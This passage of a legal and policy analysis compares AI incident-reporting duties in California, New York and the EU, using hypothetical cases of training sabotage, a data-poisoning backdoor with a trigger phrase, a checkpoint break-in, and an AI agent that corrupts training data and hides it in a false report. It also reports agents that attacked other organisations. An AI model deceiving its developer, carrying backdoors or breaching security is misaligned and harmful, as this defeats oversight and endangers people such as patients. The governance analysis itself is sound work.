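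The whistleblower rules cover some training runs that the reporting duty doesn't. Their definitions refer to foundation models, so an employee can report a danger from a run that hasn't yet reached 10^26 operations.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with an officer or director accused in the report. If a covered employee used the channel in Case A, the board could hear about the weak controls months before any regulator did. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone could therefore use the channel properly and still lose a retaliation claim.

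Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version protected contractors as well as employees, but the enacted rules do not mention contractors. If the auditor in Case B works for an outside firm, they have no protection from retaliation under SB 53, even though they may know more about the backdoor than anyone on the developer's staff. A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that they are an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises AI companies to check that their contractors follow the rules too, because California defines employees and joint employers broadly.

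Sources also disagree about what an employee who suffers retaliation can win. Greenberg Traurig lists damages, injunctions and legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and a proper time limit for claims, which it expects to make lawsuits long and expensive. The new section provides only for legal fees and injunctions, but its remedies are cumulative with those in other laws. Greenberg Traurig is therefore probably right that damages are available, although the employee would have to claim them under other California law. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This burden of proof may deter a company more than the state's $10,000 fine.

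New York's act has no whistleblower section, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and reports of a substantial danger to the public. An outside auditor in Case B may therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

### The EU's cybersecurity duty

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The outcome of an attack doesn't prove whether security was adequate, because no company can stop every attacker and an attack can fail even when security is inadequate. In Case C, the integrity check prevented the damage, but the intruder still got in with stolen credentials.

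Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives signatories a more definite standard. They set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups without government backing. The glossary describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If the intruder in Case C needed only one stolen password, the developer's defences fell well short of stopping a group like that.

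An appendix lists security measures, and a signatory that departs from one must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective. Most of the measures protect secrecy, for example by encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy, limiting access to the weights and raising an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. None requires a check that stored weights are unchanged, although such a check saved the developer in Case C.

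The measures on insiders include background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the weights, training on how to recognise insider threats, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that keep a model from copying itself out. The Code lists one measure to reduce the risk of sabotage to training, which is checking the training data for signs of tampering. That would help in Cases B and D, but it would not have found the change in Case A, because the employee altered the training code. Signatories must also review software that can access the weights, which arguably includes training code, but they review it for vulnerabilities and data leaks.

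A developer in Case A could therefore carry out every listed measure and still lose 20 days to an insider. It could argue that it followed the Code, but the stronger argument is that it hadn't met the Code's objective of reducing sabotage. The Commission could ask why one person was able to change the code unnoticed. The word "adequate" in the act supports asking this even of companies that haven't signed the Code.

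Signatories may phase in security as a model becomes more capable. Like the Code's exemption for weak models, this makes sense as protection against theft but less sense against sabotage. A backdoor planted on day 2 of a run may survive into the finished model, which is by then powerful, and the tampering is hard to trace.

### What signatories must tell the AI Office

Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. The report must explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable, how they trained it, what security measures they took and where those measures depart from the Code's list. It also includes available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. In Case B, an outside auditor's findings could reach the AI Office this way. In Case A, there is no Model Report for the discarded model, and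 the report for its replacement would describe the developer's security but might not mention the security failure.

A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because of a near miss or a change in a model's tendencies. In Case D, this duty probably applies if the agent's model is already on the EU market. The report must describe how the developer uses the model to develop other models, and any statement that the agent prepares training data reliably is now wrong. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the update, and five business days to give it to the AI Office once the company has approved it. For its most capable models, a signatory normally updates the report every six months anyway.

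A signatory must also reassess its safety framework if it has reason to think that it isn't following the framework or that the framework is no longer adequate. The assessment must record each instance of non-compliance and the reasons for it. In Case A, it should record that an employee bypassed code review. The Code doesn't require signatories to send the assessment to the AI Office, but they must send any revised framework within five business days of its approval, with a changelog that explains how and why it changed. A developer that finds its framework adequate and fixes the problem without revising it doesn't have to send anything.

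The Code also lists protection from retaliation as an indicator of a healthy risk culture. This covers any person who learned of a systemic risk through work for the signatory, which would include an outside auditor. But the protection is only an example of good practice, so an auditor could not rely on it as firmly as on a statute.

### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission can question developers without waiting for an incident report. It first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked developers about safety, security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August and adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Mondaq's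 *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents model providers.

The security questions covered protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks", according to Mondaq. Human risks presumably include employees like the one in Case A, and AI-related risks would include the agent in Case D. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies have no duty to answer a simple request when it concerns certain AI systems, but that Article 91 lets the Commission *require* documents and information from model providers. An incorrect or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

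If a developer received these questions after day 40 of Case A, whether it had to disclose the sabotage would depend on what the Commission asked. If the Commission asked how the company protects training from insiders, an answer that described the approval rule but left out that an employee had just defeated it would be misleading. A developer in Case D would face the same problem if asked about monitoring its agents. If the Commission finds an answer insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself.

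The digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents after their agents attacked other organisations, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents. Both incidents had victims outside the company. Case A has no outside victim who could alert the AI Office, but an employee might report the sabotage through the whistleblower tool that the office has also launched.

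### What regulators would learn, and how late

The table assumes that the developer is large, has signed the Code and files no incident report anywhere.

| | California and New York | AI Office | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Probably nothing, unless the developer changes its framework and explains why | Perhaps a changelog entry, then a general account of security in the next Model Report | Within 30 days of a framework change in the states; for the Model Report, at least 70 days after discovery |
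| Case B | That an audit found a backdoor, if the audit was part of a catastrophic-risk assessment | The same, perhaps with the auditor's report | At release |
| Case C | Probably nothing | A description of security measures, perhaps with an outside security review | At release |
| Case D | A new assessment of the agent's risk | An updated Model Report, if the agent's model is on the EU market | Up to about four months in New York; in the EU, five business days after the company approves the update |

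A developer that abandons the backdoored model in Case B never has to publish a transparency report or submit a Model Report for it. The outsider's pages would remain online, where other developers could collect them, and regulators would not know to warn anyone.

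## Deadlines, filing and harm that appears later

A developer that must report an incident has between 24 hours and 15 days to do so. In all three regimes, that period starts when the developer learns something, so months of undetected tampering don't count toward it. Each law describes the starting point differently.

| Rule | Time allowed | Starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovers the critical safety incident |
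| New York | 72 hours | Determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that one has |
| Both states, imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Code, disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
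| Code, death | 10 days | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days | Becomes aware that its model was involved |

A panel that Governor Newsom convened wants to cut California's reporting deadline to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

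### What counts as discovery

California's section 22757.13, as reproduced on the legal research site CounselStack, requires a report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". A California Assembly analysis of the bill instead counts the 15 days from the incident itself, which can't be right for hidden tampering. If Case A were reportable, the deadline under the analysis's count would have passed on day 35, five days before the colleague found the change.

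The act doesn't define "discovering". A guide for company lawyers on Mondaq advises developers to write their own definition. That is sensible, but a definition that required a memo signed by the general counsel would let the company start the reporting period whenever it liked. On a natural reading, a developer discovers an incident when it knows the facts that make it one, whether or not a lawyer has matched them to a clause. A bug ticket about a forged log might count as discovery, even if the engineer who wrote it had never heard of SB 53, but a ticket about a strange error probably wouldn't.

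New York's rule leaves less room for argument about when the deadline starts. According to the insurance publisher IRMI's close restatement of the act, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it, even if the developer never reaches a determination. If the developer forms that belief and makes a determination on different dates, counting from the earlier date is safer.

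Case D is the most likely to be reportable in California and New York. Suppose an engineer notices on Monday 1 March 2027 that the agent's report doesn't match the data. At 2 pm on Wednesday, investigators find working notes in which the agent recorded the corruption it was hiding. On 15 March a risk committee concludes that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

In New York, the 72 hours probably started at 2 pm on Wednesday 3 March and ended at 2 pm on Saturday 6 March. In California, the report was due on 16 March, counting from the mismatch, or on 18 March, counting from the notes. A developer that counted from the committee's conclusion on 15 March would file by 30 March, and would have to explain what it learned on the 15th that it hadn't known on the 3rd. It could answer that the definition includes increased risk, which takes time to judge. That justifies a delay of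 a few days, but not much more, because both states accept amended reports.

Under the Code, a signatory that knows of an injury but has no reason to connect it with its model isn't yet late. Once it reasonably suspects a connection, it can't wait for proof. The only time limit for a company that hasn't signed is "without undue delay" in Article 55, but the Commission would probably still compare the company's timing with the Code's limits.

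### Imminent danger

The 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police or a public safety agency, which may not be the office that receives incident reports. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) loosely describes this rule as applying to incidents that involve death or serious injury. The statute covers danger still to come, so the rule can apply before anyone is hurt and doesn't apply to an incident that caused a death but poses no further risk.

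However, the rule applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident, and most clauses of that definition require harm first. Before anyone is hurt, the rule will therefore mostly matter for deception, for example if the agent in Case D had also been controlling equipment in a chemical plant. A developer that knows of a live danger should call the authorities without first working out whether the rule applies.

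A developer that makes an urgent call to the police under the 24-hour rule should still file the 15-day report, because the two go to different bodies for different reasons. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which a developer might misread to mean that the call replaces the report.

### Case C, found on a Monday

Suppose the integrity check in Case C catches the altered checkpoint on Monday 1 February 2027, late in the run. The developer has signed the Code and plans to release the model in the EU. On Monday its staff can't tell whether an intruder or a faulty disk altered the checkpoint. On Tuesday they find the stolen credentials in the access logs.

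If the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach, Tuesday is the most likely date of awareness, and the five days end on Sunday 7 February. They end on Saturday if counted from Monday. The Code uses "business days" for some other documents but only "days" here, so the developer should aim to file by Friday 5 February.

According to act legal, the initial report must include seven of the nine items on the Code's list: the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis and any pattern of near misses can follow later. If the developer doesn't yet know whether the intruder copied the checkpoint, it says so in the report.

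Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, so the next is due by 5 March. If the developer resolves the incident on 12 March, the final report is due within 60 days, by 11 May. The Commission's template has no field that marks a report as initial, intermediate or final, according to act legal, so the developer should state the type of report in the text.

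No reporting period starts in California or New York, because nobody has been hurt. The developer should still write down its reasons by Thursday 4 February, because New York's 72 hours would end then if a lawyer later decided that Monday's facts had been enough to start the period.

### A backdoor found in March that injures someone in June

The next timeline changes the end of Case B. The auditor finds the backdoor on Tuesday 2 March 2027, and its trigger phrase makes the model write unsafe calculations into medical software. The developer trains the model to answer that phrase normally instead of retraining it without the poisoned pages. On Friday 5 March it decides it has nothing to report, and on 20 April it releases the model. A slightly different phrase still triggers the backdoor. A programmer pastes text containing that phrase into a prompt while using the model to write dosing software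 for a hospital.

| Date in June 2027 | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10 | The software gives a patient an overdose that puts them in intensive care | None yet, because the developer doesn't know |
| Monday 14, 10 am | The hospital sends the developer the faulty code and an account of the injury | Cautious start for California and for the Code's 15 days, both ending on 29 June |
| Tuesday 15, 4 pm | An engineer finds a variant of the March trigger in the programmer's prompt | New York's 72 hours end on Friday 18 June at 4 pm |
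| Thursday 17 | The engineer reproduces the fault | Latest plausible start for California, ending on 2 July |

The injury meets the requirement that was missing under the state clauses in March. The clause on loss of control causing bodily injury fits best, because the developer didn't know that a stranger's phrase still triggered the backdoor. The clause on weights may also apply, if training on poisoned pages counts as an unauthorised modification. Meeting either clause is enough, but the developer's report should give the reasons for both. If an intruder had planted the same backdoor by editing a checkpoint, the clause on weights would plainly be met, but the clause on catastrophic risk would not, because only one patient was hurt.

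If other hospitals use the same software, the developer knows by Tuesday afternoon that more patients could be overdosed, and it has until 4 pm on Wednesday to tell an appropriate authority.

The March audit didn't start the reporting period in California or New York, because no critical safety incident existed until 10 June. The EU deadline may have started earlier, because a breach can be reportable there even if it injures no one. If the AI Office decides that the backdoor was already a serious cybersecurity breach when the auditor found it, the five-day deadline passed on 7 March, and the June report reveals that the developer missed it.

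The Code's limit can also get shorter. If the patient died on 20 June, the ten-day limit for deaths would apply. It would run from the hospital's message and end on 24 June.

### What the March record must contain

The engineer could make the connection on 15 June only because someone had written down the trigger phrase in March. The record should contain at least:

- the exact phrase, the hidden behaviour, and the prompts the auditor used
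- the poisoned pages and a copy of the weights as the auditor found them, with their hashes
- the model's operation count, and every product, customer or later model that received the model or its output
- what staff did to remove the backdoor and what they didn't test, such as variants of the phrase
- the reason for each conclusion, clause by clause, including the developer's view on whether poisoning modifies the weights
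- who decided, on what date, and which facts they were missing
- the events that would change the answer, and the person whom staff must tell if one happens

A record that contains only "not reportable" is nearly useless in June, because nobody can tell whether the developer decided this because no injury had occurred, which is no longer true, or because it took the view that poisoned data never modifies weights, which it might still defend.

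A full record has a drawback, because it proves that the company knew about the backdoor and released the model anyway. But the audit would probably prove that even without the record, and gaps in the record also raise questions. Lecher reported that when California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026, he complained that the company had failed to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

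### What a state report contains and who can send one

On both California's and New York's forms, the filer gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and states whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. In Case D the developer would give the dates of both the corruption and the false report, explain what the deception revealed about the agent, and say that the incident was associated with internal use.

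Members of the public can also file, so the auditor in Case B or the colleague in Case A could send a report without the developer's agreement. In both states, the receiving office must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public.

California's encouragement to report incidents involving smaller foundation models doesn't extend to events that fall outside the definition altogether, such as Case A. A developer can still report such an event, but the confidentiality rule may not protect the report. The exemption from California's public-records law covers "a report of a critical safety incident" submitted under the section. A company that files as a courtesy, and writes that the event does not qualify, weakens its claim to the exemption. If a company is unsure, its report should explain why the event *may* qualify. Either company could still try to rely on other exemptions,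 such as those that protect trade secrets.

State offices can still share exempt reports with other parts of government. California's Attorney General and emergency office may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before doing so. New York's office may send them to other governmental entities at its discretion, must consider sending them to the Attorney General, and *may* weigh the same risks, according to IRMI. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information obtained under the Act.

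*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced in October that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Reporting through a federal channel doesn't replace a state report unless the state office has formally designated the federal standard and the developer has declared that it will follow that standard.

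### What California has published

The reporting duty started on 1 January 2026, before the state had a system to receive reports. According to the article on Mondaq, the official system was still unreleased at the end of that month, and the emergency office's website listed contact details in the meantime. The office has since opened its portal.

On the portal's page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES invites developers and the public to file confidentially. The page doesn't explain when an incident counts as discovered or give examples of events that qualify. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the choices California makes in implementing the law.

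The page gives no figure for reports received in 2026 either. The first may come in the annual report that the office must send the Legislature. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of such reports, gives the annual report's due date as 1 January 2027 and lists no filing so far. As Johnson (2025) pointed out, the report will be anonymised, so the public won't learn which models were involved. It will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so it may leave out some that the public reported.

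### Fines and who faces them

| | Maximum fine | Who faces it |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers |
| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it signed the Code |

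In both states, only the Attorney General can seek these fines, and the amount depends on how severe the violation was. The fines cover missing reports, materially misleading statements and a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

Section 22757.13 applies the 15-day reporting duty to every frontier developer, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes it as a duty for large developers. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue must therefore report, but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't. California might still sue it under the Unfair Competition Law.

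The state penalties are small beside the cost of training. A large developer that hid Case D from both states would risk $2 million for two first violations, or a third of one per cent of the cost of a $600 million training run. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which can be a heavy burden for a start-up.

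The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, so a developer that decided wrongly but kept a dated record of its reasons is in a much better position than one that never considered the question.

New York's act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else, such as the employee in Case A, is responsible for the harm. That argument might help in a lawsuit over damage, but it doesn't excuse failing to report.

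### Errors that show up later

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Treating the first bug ticket as no discovery | The ticket describes the forged log two weeks before the discovery date in the report |
| Waiting for proof of intent | The technical findings were complete in the first week, and the file then contains a month of interviews |
| Recording a conclusion without reasons | After an injury, nobody can say which missing fact made the earlier event unreportable |
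| Telling regulators different things | Two filings about one break-in give different dates, or differ on whether the intruder reached the weights |

None of the definitions requires a motive, so a developer can report before it has proof of intent, even when a colleague is under suspicion and the urge to wait is strongest. It can report that someone made an unapproved change without naming or accusing anyone, and add the motive in an amended report.

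A company can properly give regulators different conclusions about the same event, but the facts it gives them have to match. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, while California officials maintained that it fell below the state's threshold. The safest method is to keep a single dated chronology, send each regulator the relevant parts, and attach a separate legal explanation for each one.

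## Proposals to make tampering reportable without harm

The public learned from Hugging Face in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into the company's systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts the incident and concludes that developers need better information-sharing requirements.

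Cases A to D have no outside victim who could disclose the tampering first. If the law also lets the developer keep quiet, the authorities will probably learn of the tampering only if an employee tells them. Some people want to drop the harm requirement for this reason. Others want to keep it because they expect that regulators would otherwise be overwhelmed by reports about trivial events and ordinary bugs.

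### What an early warning would achieve

AGORA's copy of SB 53 includes a finding that prompt reports keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". An emerging risk has usually not hurt anyone yet, so this finding fits poorly with clauses that apply only after an injury.

In one version of Case B, the auditor finds a backdoor on 2 March 2027, the developer patches a single trigger phrase, and a patient receives an overdose on 10 June. Under present law, California might get a report by 29 June. If the 15-day rule required no injury, the report would be due on 17 March, 34 days before the developer released the model and 85 days before the overdose.

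It's less clear what the state would do with the report. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a release, and the office's form doesn't ask how the developer repaired the model. An official could still ask whether anyone had tested variants of the phrase, the step the developer missed.

Other developers would benefit most from a warning in Case B, because their software may be collecting the same poisoned pages. But SB 53 lets the state share reports only with other parts of government. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have separately agreed to share information about threats including "unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier models". The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how they use the agreement.

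A warning would also be useful in Case C, because the intruder may try the same method on another laboratory. It would be least useful in Case A, because the corrupted model is gone. A dismissed saboteur could apply for a job with a competitor, but the state could hardly circulate an unproven accusation.

### Fixing a backdoor before anyone uses it

Before release, a developer can fix a backdoor by retraining or discarding one model. After release, it also has to find the affected customers, the software they wrote with the model, and any later models trained on its output. If it published the weights for download, it can't get them back.

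Defenders of the harm requirement can reply that developers already have good reason to fix backdoors early, even without a reporting duty. That is true in Case A, where the developer bears the whole $133 million loss. In Case B, the developer might have to pay as much as $600 million for retraining. A patch for one phrase would cost it very little, but patients would suffer if the patch failed. A report would help here if the form included a question that made the developer explain its repair to someone who doesn't have to pay for it.

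### Near misses in aviation

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* has a working definition of an incident that includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't (2025). The paper doesn't claim that a regulator could use the definition as it stands. It also draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, including when to make reporting mandatory or voluntary (2026).

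Aviation is the usual model. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, people who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss almost always get immunity from discipline. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can demand evidence. AI has no equivalent of either arrangement. The AI Incident Database lists roughly 1,600 incidents, and the post's author knew of none that anyone with the power to demand answers had investigated.

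Pooling reports would help developers because sabotage is rare at any one company. As an invented example, if eight developers each suffered one serious act of sabotage every four years, each would learn little from its own record, but an office that received every report would see two cases a year. California's annual report on incidents could not include Cases A to C, because the current definition leaves them out.

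Aviation is a weaker precedent for a reporting duty than it seems. Its near-miss reports are voluntary and come with immunity, whereas a wider SB 53 would require reports under threat of a fine. Most near misses are also honest mistakes, and describing them doesn't help anyone repeat them, but an account of how the employee in Case A went unnoticed for 20 days could help another saboteur. Reports would also be hard to anonymize, because few companies do $600 million training runs.

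Within the company, immunity would be useful for employees other than the saboteur. If a second engineer in Case A had approved the change without reading it, that engineer might stay quiet for fear of punishment, and the developer would lose its best evidence of how the change got through.

### Floods of reports, and bugs that look like sabotage

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) argues that many near misses and false positives fall below the threshold for formal reporting and generally suit voluntary channels better. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in a high threshold, but a low one can bury serious incidents among minor reports. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered an employee who opened a folder of checkpoints without permission. If ten developers each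 recorded four such lapses a week, the state would receive more than 2,000 reports a year, one of which might describe the intruder in Case C.

The penalties would add to the large number of reports. A large developer can pay up to $1 million for failing to file a required report but nothing for filing an unnecessary one, so its lawyers would file whenever they had doubts.

So far, though, the public evidence points to too few reports rather than too many. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. Even if all 80 or more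 losses of control in California's complaint against OpenAI had been reportable, a small office could have read the reports.

None of the four cases is trivial, so the risk of too many reports is mainly a reason to word the rule carefully. The objection about bugs, which applies to all four cases at the start of an investigation, is harder to answer. For example, the changed code in Case A might be an honest error, and a faulty disk might have altered the checkpoint in Case C.

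A rule that covers only "sabotage" lets a developer delay its report for weeks while it looks for proof of intent, but a rule that ignores intent covers every expensive bug. The best solution is to require a report when there are signs of concealment, such as a forged approval, a deleted log entry or a disguised change. Investigators can often find these in days. The law could also let developers withdraw a report if the cause turns out to be innocent, such as a faulty disk.

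A shorter deadline makes the problem worse. In Case A, a 48-hour limit would end on day 42, when the developer might know who changed the code but not why. Widening the definition and shortening the deadline together would probably lead to more mistaken reports than either change alone.

### Exposed weaknesses and mistaken reports

A report about Case C might reveal how an intruder got into a leading AI company. A state portal holding such reports from every developer would be an attractive target for other intruders.

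SB 53 keeps incident reports out of the public records and, in CounselStack's copy, requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports about internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". These rules protect the reports from competitors and journalists better than from hackers. The developer gets more protection by leaving out the dangerous details. In Case C it could report that someone accessed the weights but not how, and in Case B it could omit the trigger phrase. A law that made other tampering reportable would have to extend the public-records exemption to those reports.

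A mistaken report takes up some staff time and may embarrass the company. It could do far more harm to an innocent employee if the police became involved, so the first report in Case A should describe the change without naming the employee. The state could also copy a sentence from the EU's Code saying that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

A broad duty could also discourage developers from looking for problems. The developer in Case B has nothing to report if it never audits the model. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, if a company must report every escape from a test environment, regulators would see the same fall in reports whether the company trained its models not to try or ended up with models that try only when nobody is watching. A wider reporting duty therefore needs a separate duty to test and monitor.

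### Proposals from June 2025 to November 2026

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, in 2024, an expert panel produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to *California Reframes AI Regulations*, a summary of the proposed guidelines, reporting of "adverse events" should be mandatory, to stop minor problems from growing into major ones. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel, in *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy*, adds that the state could set up a public incident registry like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

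An adverse event in medicine has affected a patient, even if only mildly, so a rule modeled on pharmaceutical reporting would cover minor injuries but not Cases A to C. A rule modeled on aviation reporting could cover near misses. SB 53, which followed three months later, requires reports of neither, apart from its deception clause.

A federal bill goes further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called its rules the most comprehensive and strongest yet seen at the federal level. The Canary Institute's post lists three events that a developer would have to report within 72 hours even if they caused no harm:

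- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this
- the developer loses control of a model

The first would cover Case C and the second Case D. Case B would still fall outside both, as would Case A unless the employee had also opened the weight files without permission. The duties start on the first day that a run passes 10^26 operations, so a break-in on day 12 of a company's first large run would come before they apply. California and New York cover such a company from the start of the run, but they require an injury.

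The choice of federal definition matters because the bill would override state rules on incident reporting. According to the post, the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws affected. The bill also grants no power to investigate reports and does not protect whistleblowers. The colleague in Case A could tell the federal government about the sabotage, but this bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

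OpenAI made a narrower proposal in August. It asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data, Engadget reported. Because of the word "could", the conduct would count even if it caused no harm, and the wording closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. But the proposal would require monitoring, not reporting, and even as a reporting duty it would miss Cases A and B. In Case A, a person did the damage, and the lost work belonged to the developer. In Case B, an outsider planted text that the developer's own software collected, and nobody bypassed a third party's security.

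Cases C and D would also fall outside OpenAI's wording, because the intruder in Case C is a person and the agent in Case D damaged only its developer's data. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent *internal* security controls. That would help prevent Case D but would not require anyone to report it.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that he wanted companies' reports to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks. CalMatters describes the current law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have come true, but this description omits the law's deception clause. A rule about loss of control might also cover Case D, but it would not cover the tampering by people in the other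 three cases.

The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. The state's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), summarises the relevant recommendation as "Expand safety incident reporting", which leaves open whether an incident must still hurt someone. The state also proposes independent testing at every stage, including training. That might do more for Cases A and B than a new reporting rule, because an outside tester could find the tampering. Besides the 48-hour deadline, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch* lists a proposal to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would help an outside auditor in Case B.

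California legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting" into law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there. In New York, the RAISE Act 2.0 would require reports of significant increases in a model's risk. That wording fits a dangerous backdoor in Case B much better than the sabotage in Case A, which probably made the model less capable.

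Two policy reports from the autumn of 2026 are more general. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* calls on California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad policy and acting too late can leave the public exposed. Reports of harmless tampering would ease that dilemma by providing evidence before anyone is hurt. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

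John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. One could apply his reasoning to tampering by requiring each developer to state in its safety framework which events it will report, and then to report them. But a developer could commit to reporting very little.

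For the EU, the Institute for Law & AI recommends interpreting the AI Act according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. This would help the AI Office defend its view that serious breaches are reportable, without an amendment to the Act.

California's annual review of SB 53 is unlikely to settle whether tampering must be reported when it causes no harm. Each year the Department of Technology recommends updates to some of the act's definitions, which the California Assembly analysis describes as guidance on which entities the law should cover. The review doesn't extend to what counts as an incident, so the legislature would have to change that itself.

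It should also define the key term from the start. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

### Two candidate definitions

The first candidate is based on the act of tampering:

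*A developer must report any change to the data, code, settings or weights of a frontier model in training that a person or an AI model made without permission or by abusing permission. Planting material for the developer to collect counts as a change to the data.*

The definition would treat a model on course to pass 10^26 operations as a frontier model. It would cover all four cases and avoid the argument over whether corrupting code modifies the weights. Its main fault is that it covers too much. An engineer who skips a review to fix a typing error would trigger a report, as would a company that fills web pages with praise for its products in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. The definition would also miss a thief who copies the weights and changes nothing.

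The second candidate is based on the danger that remains:

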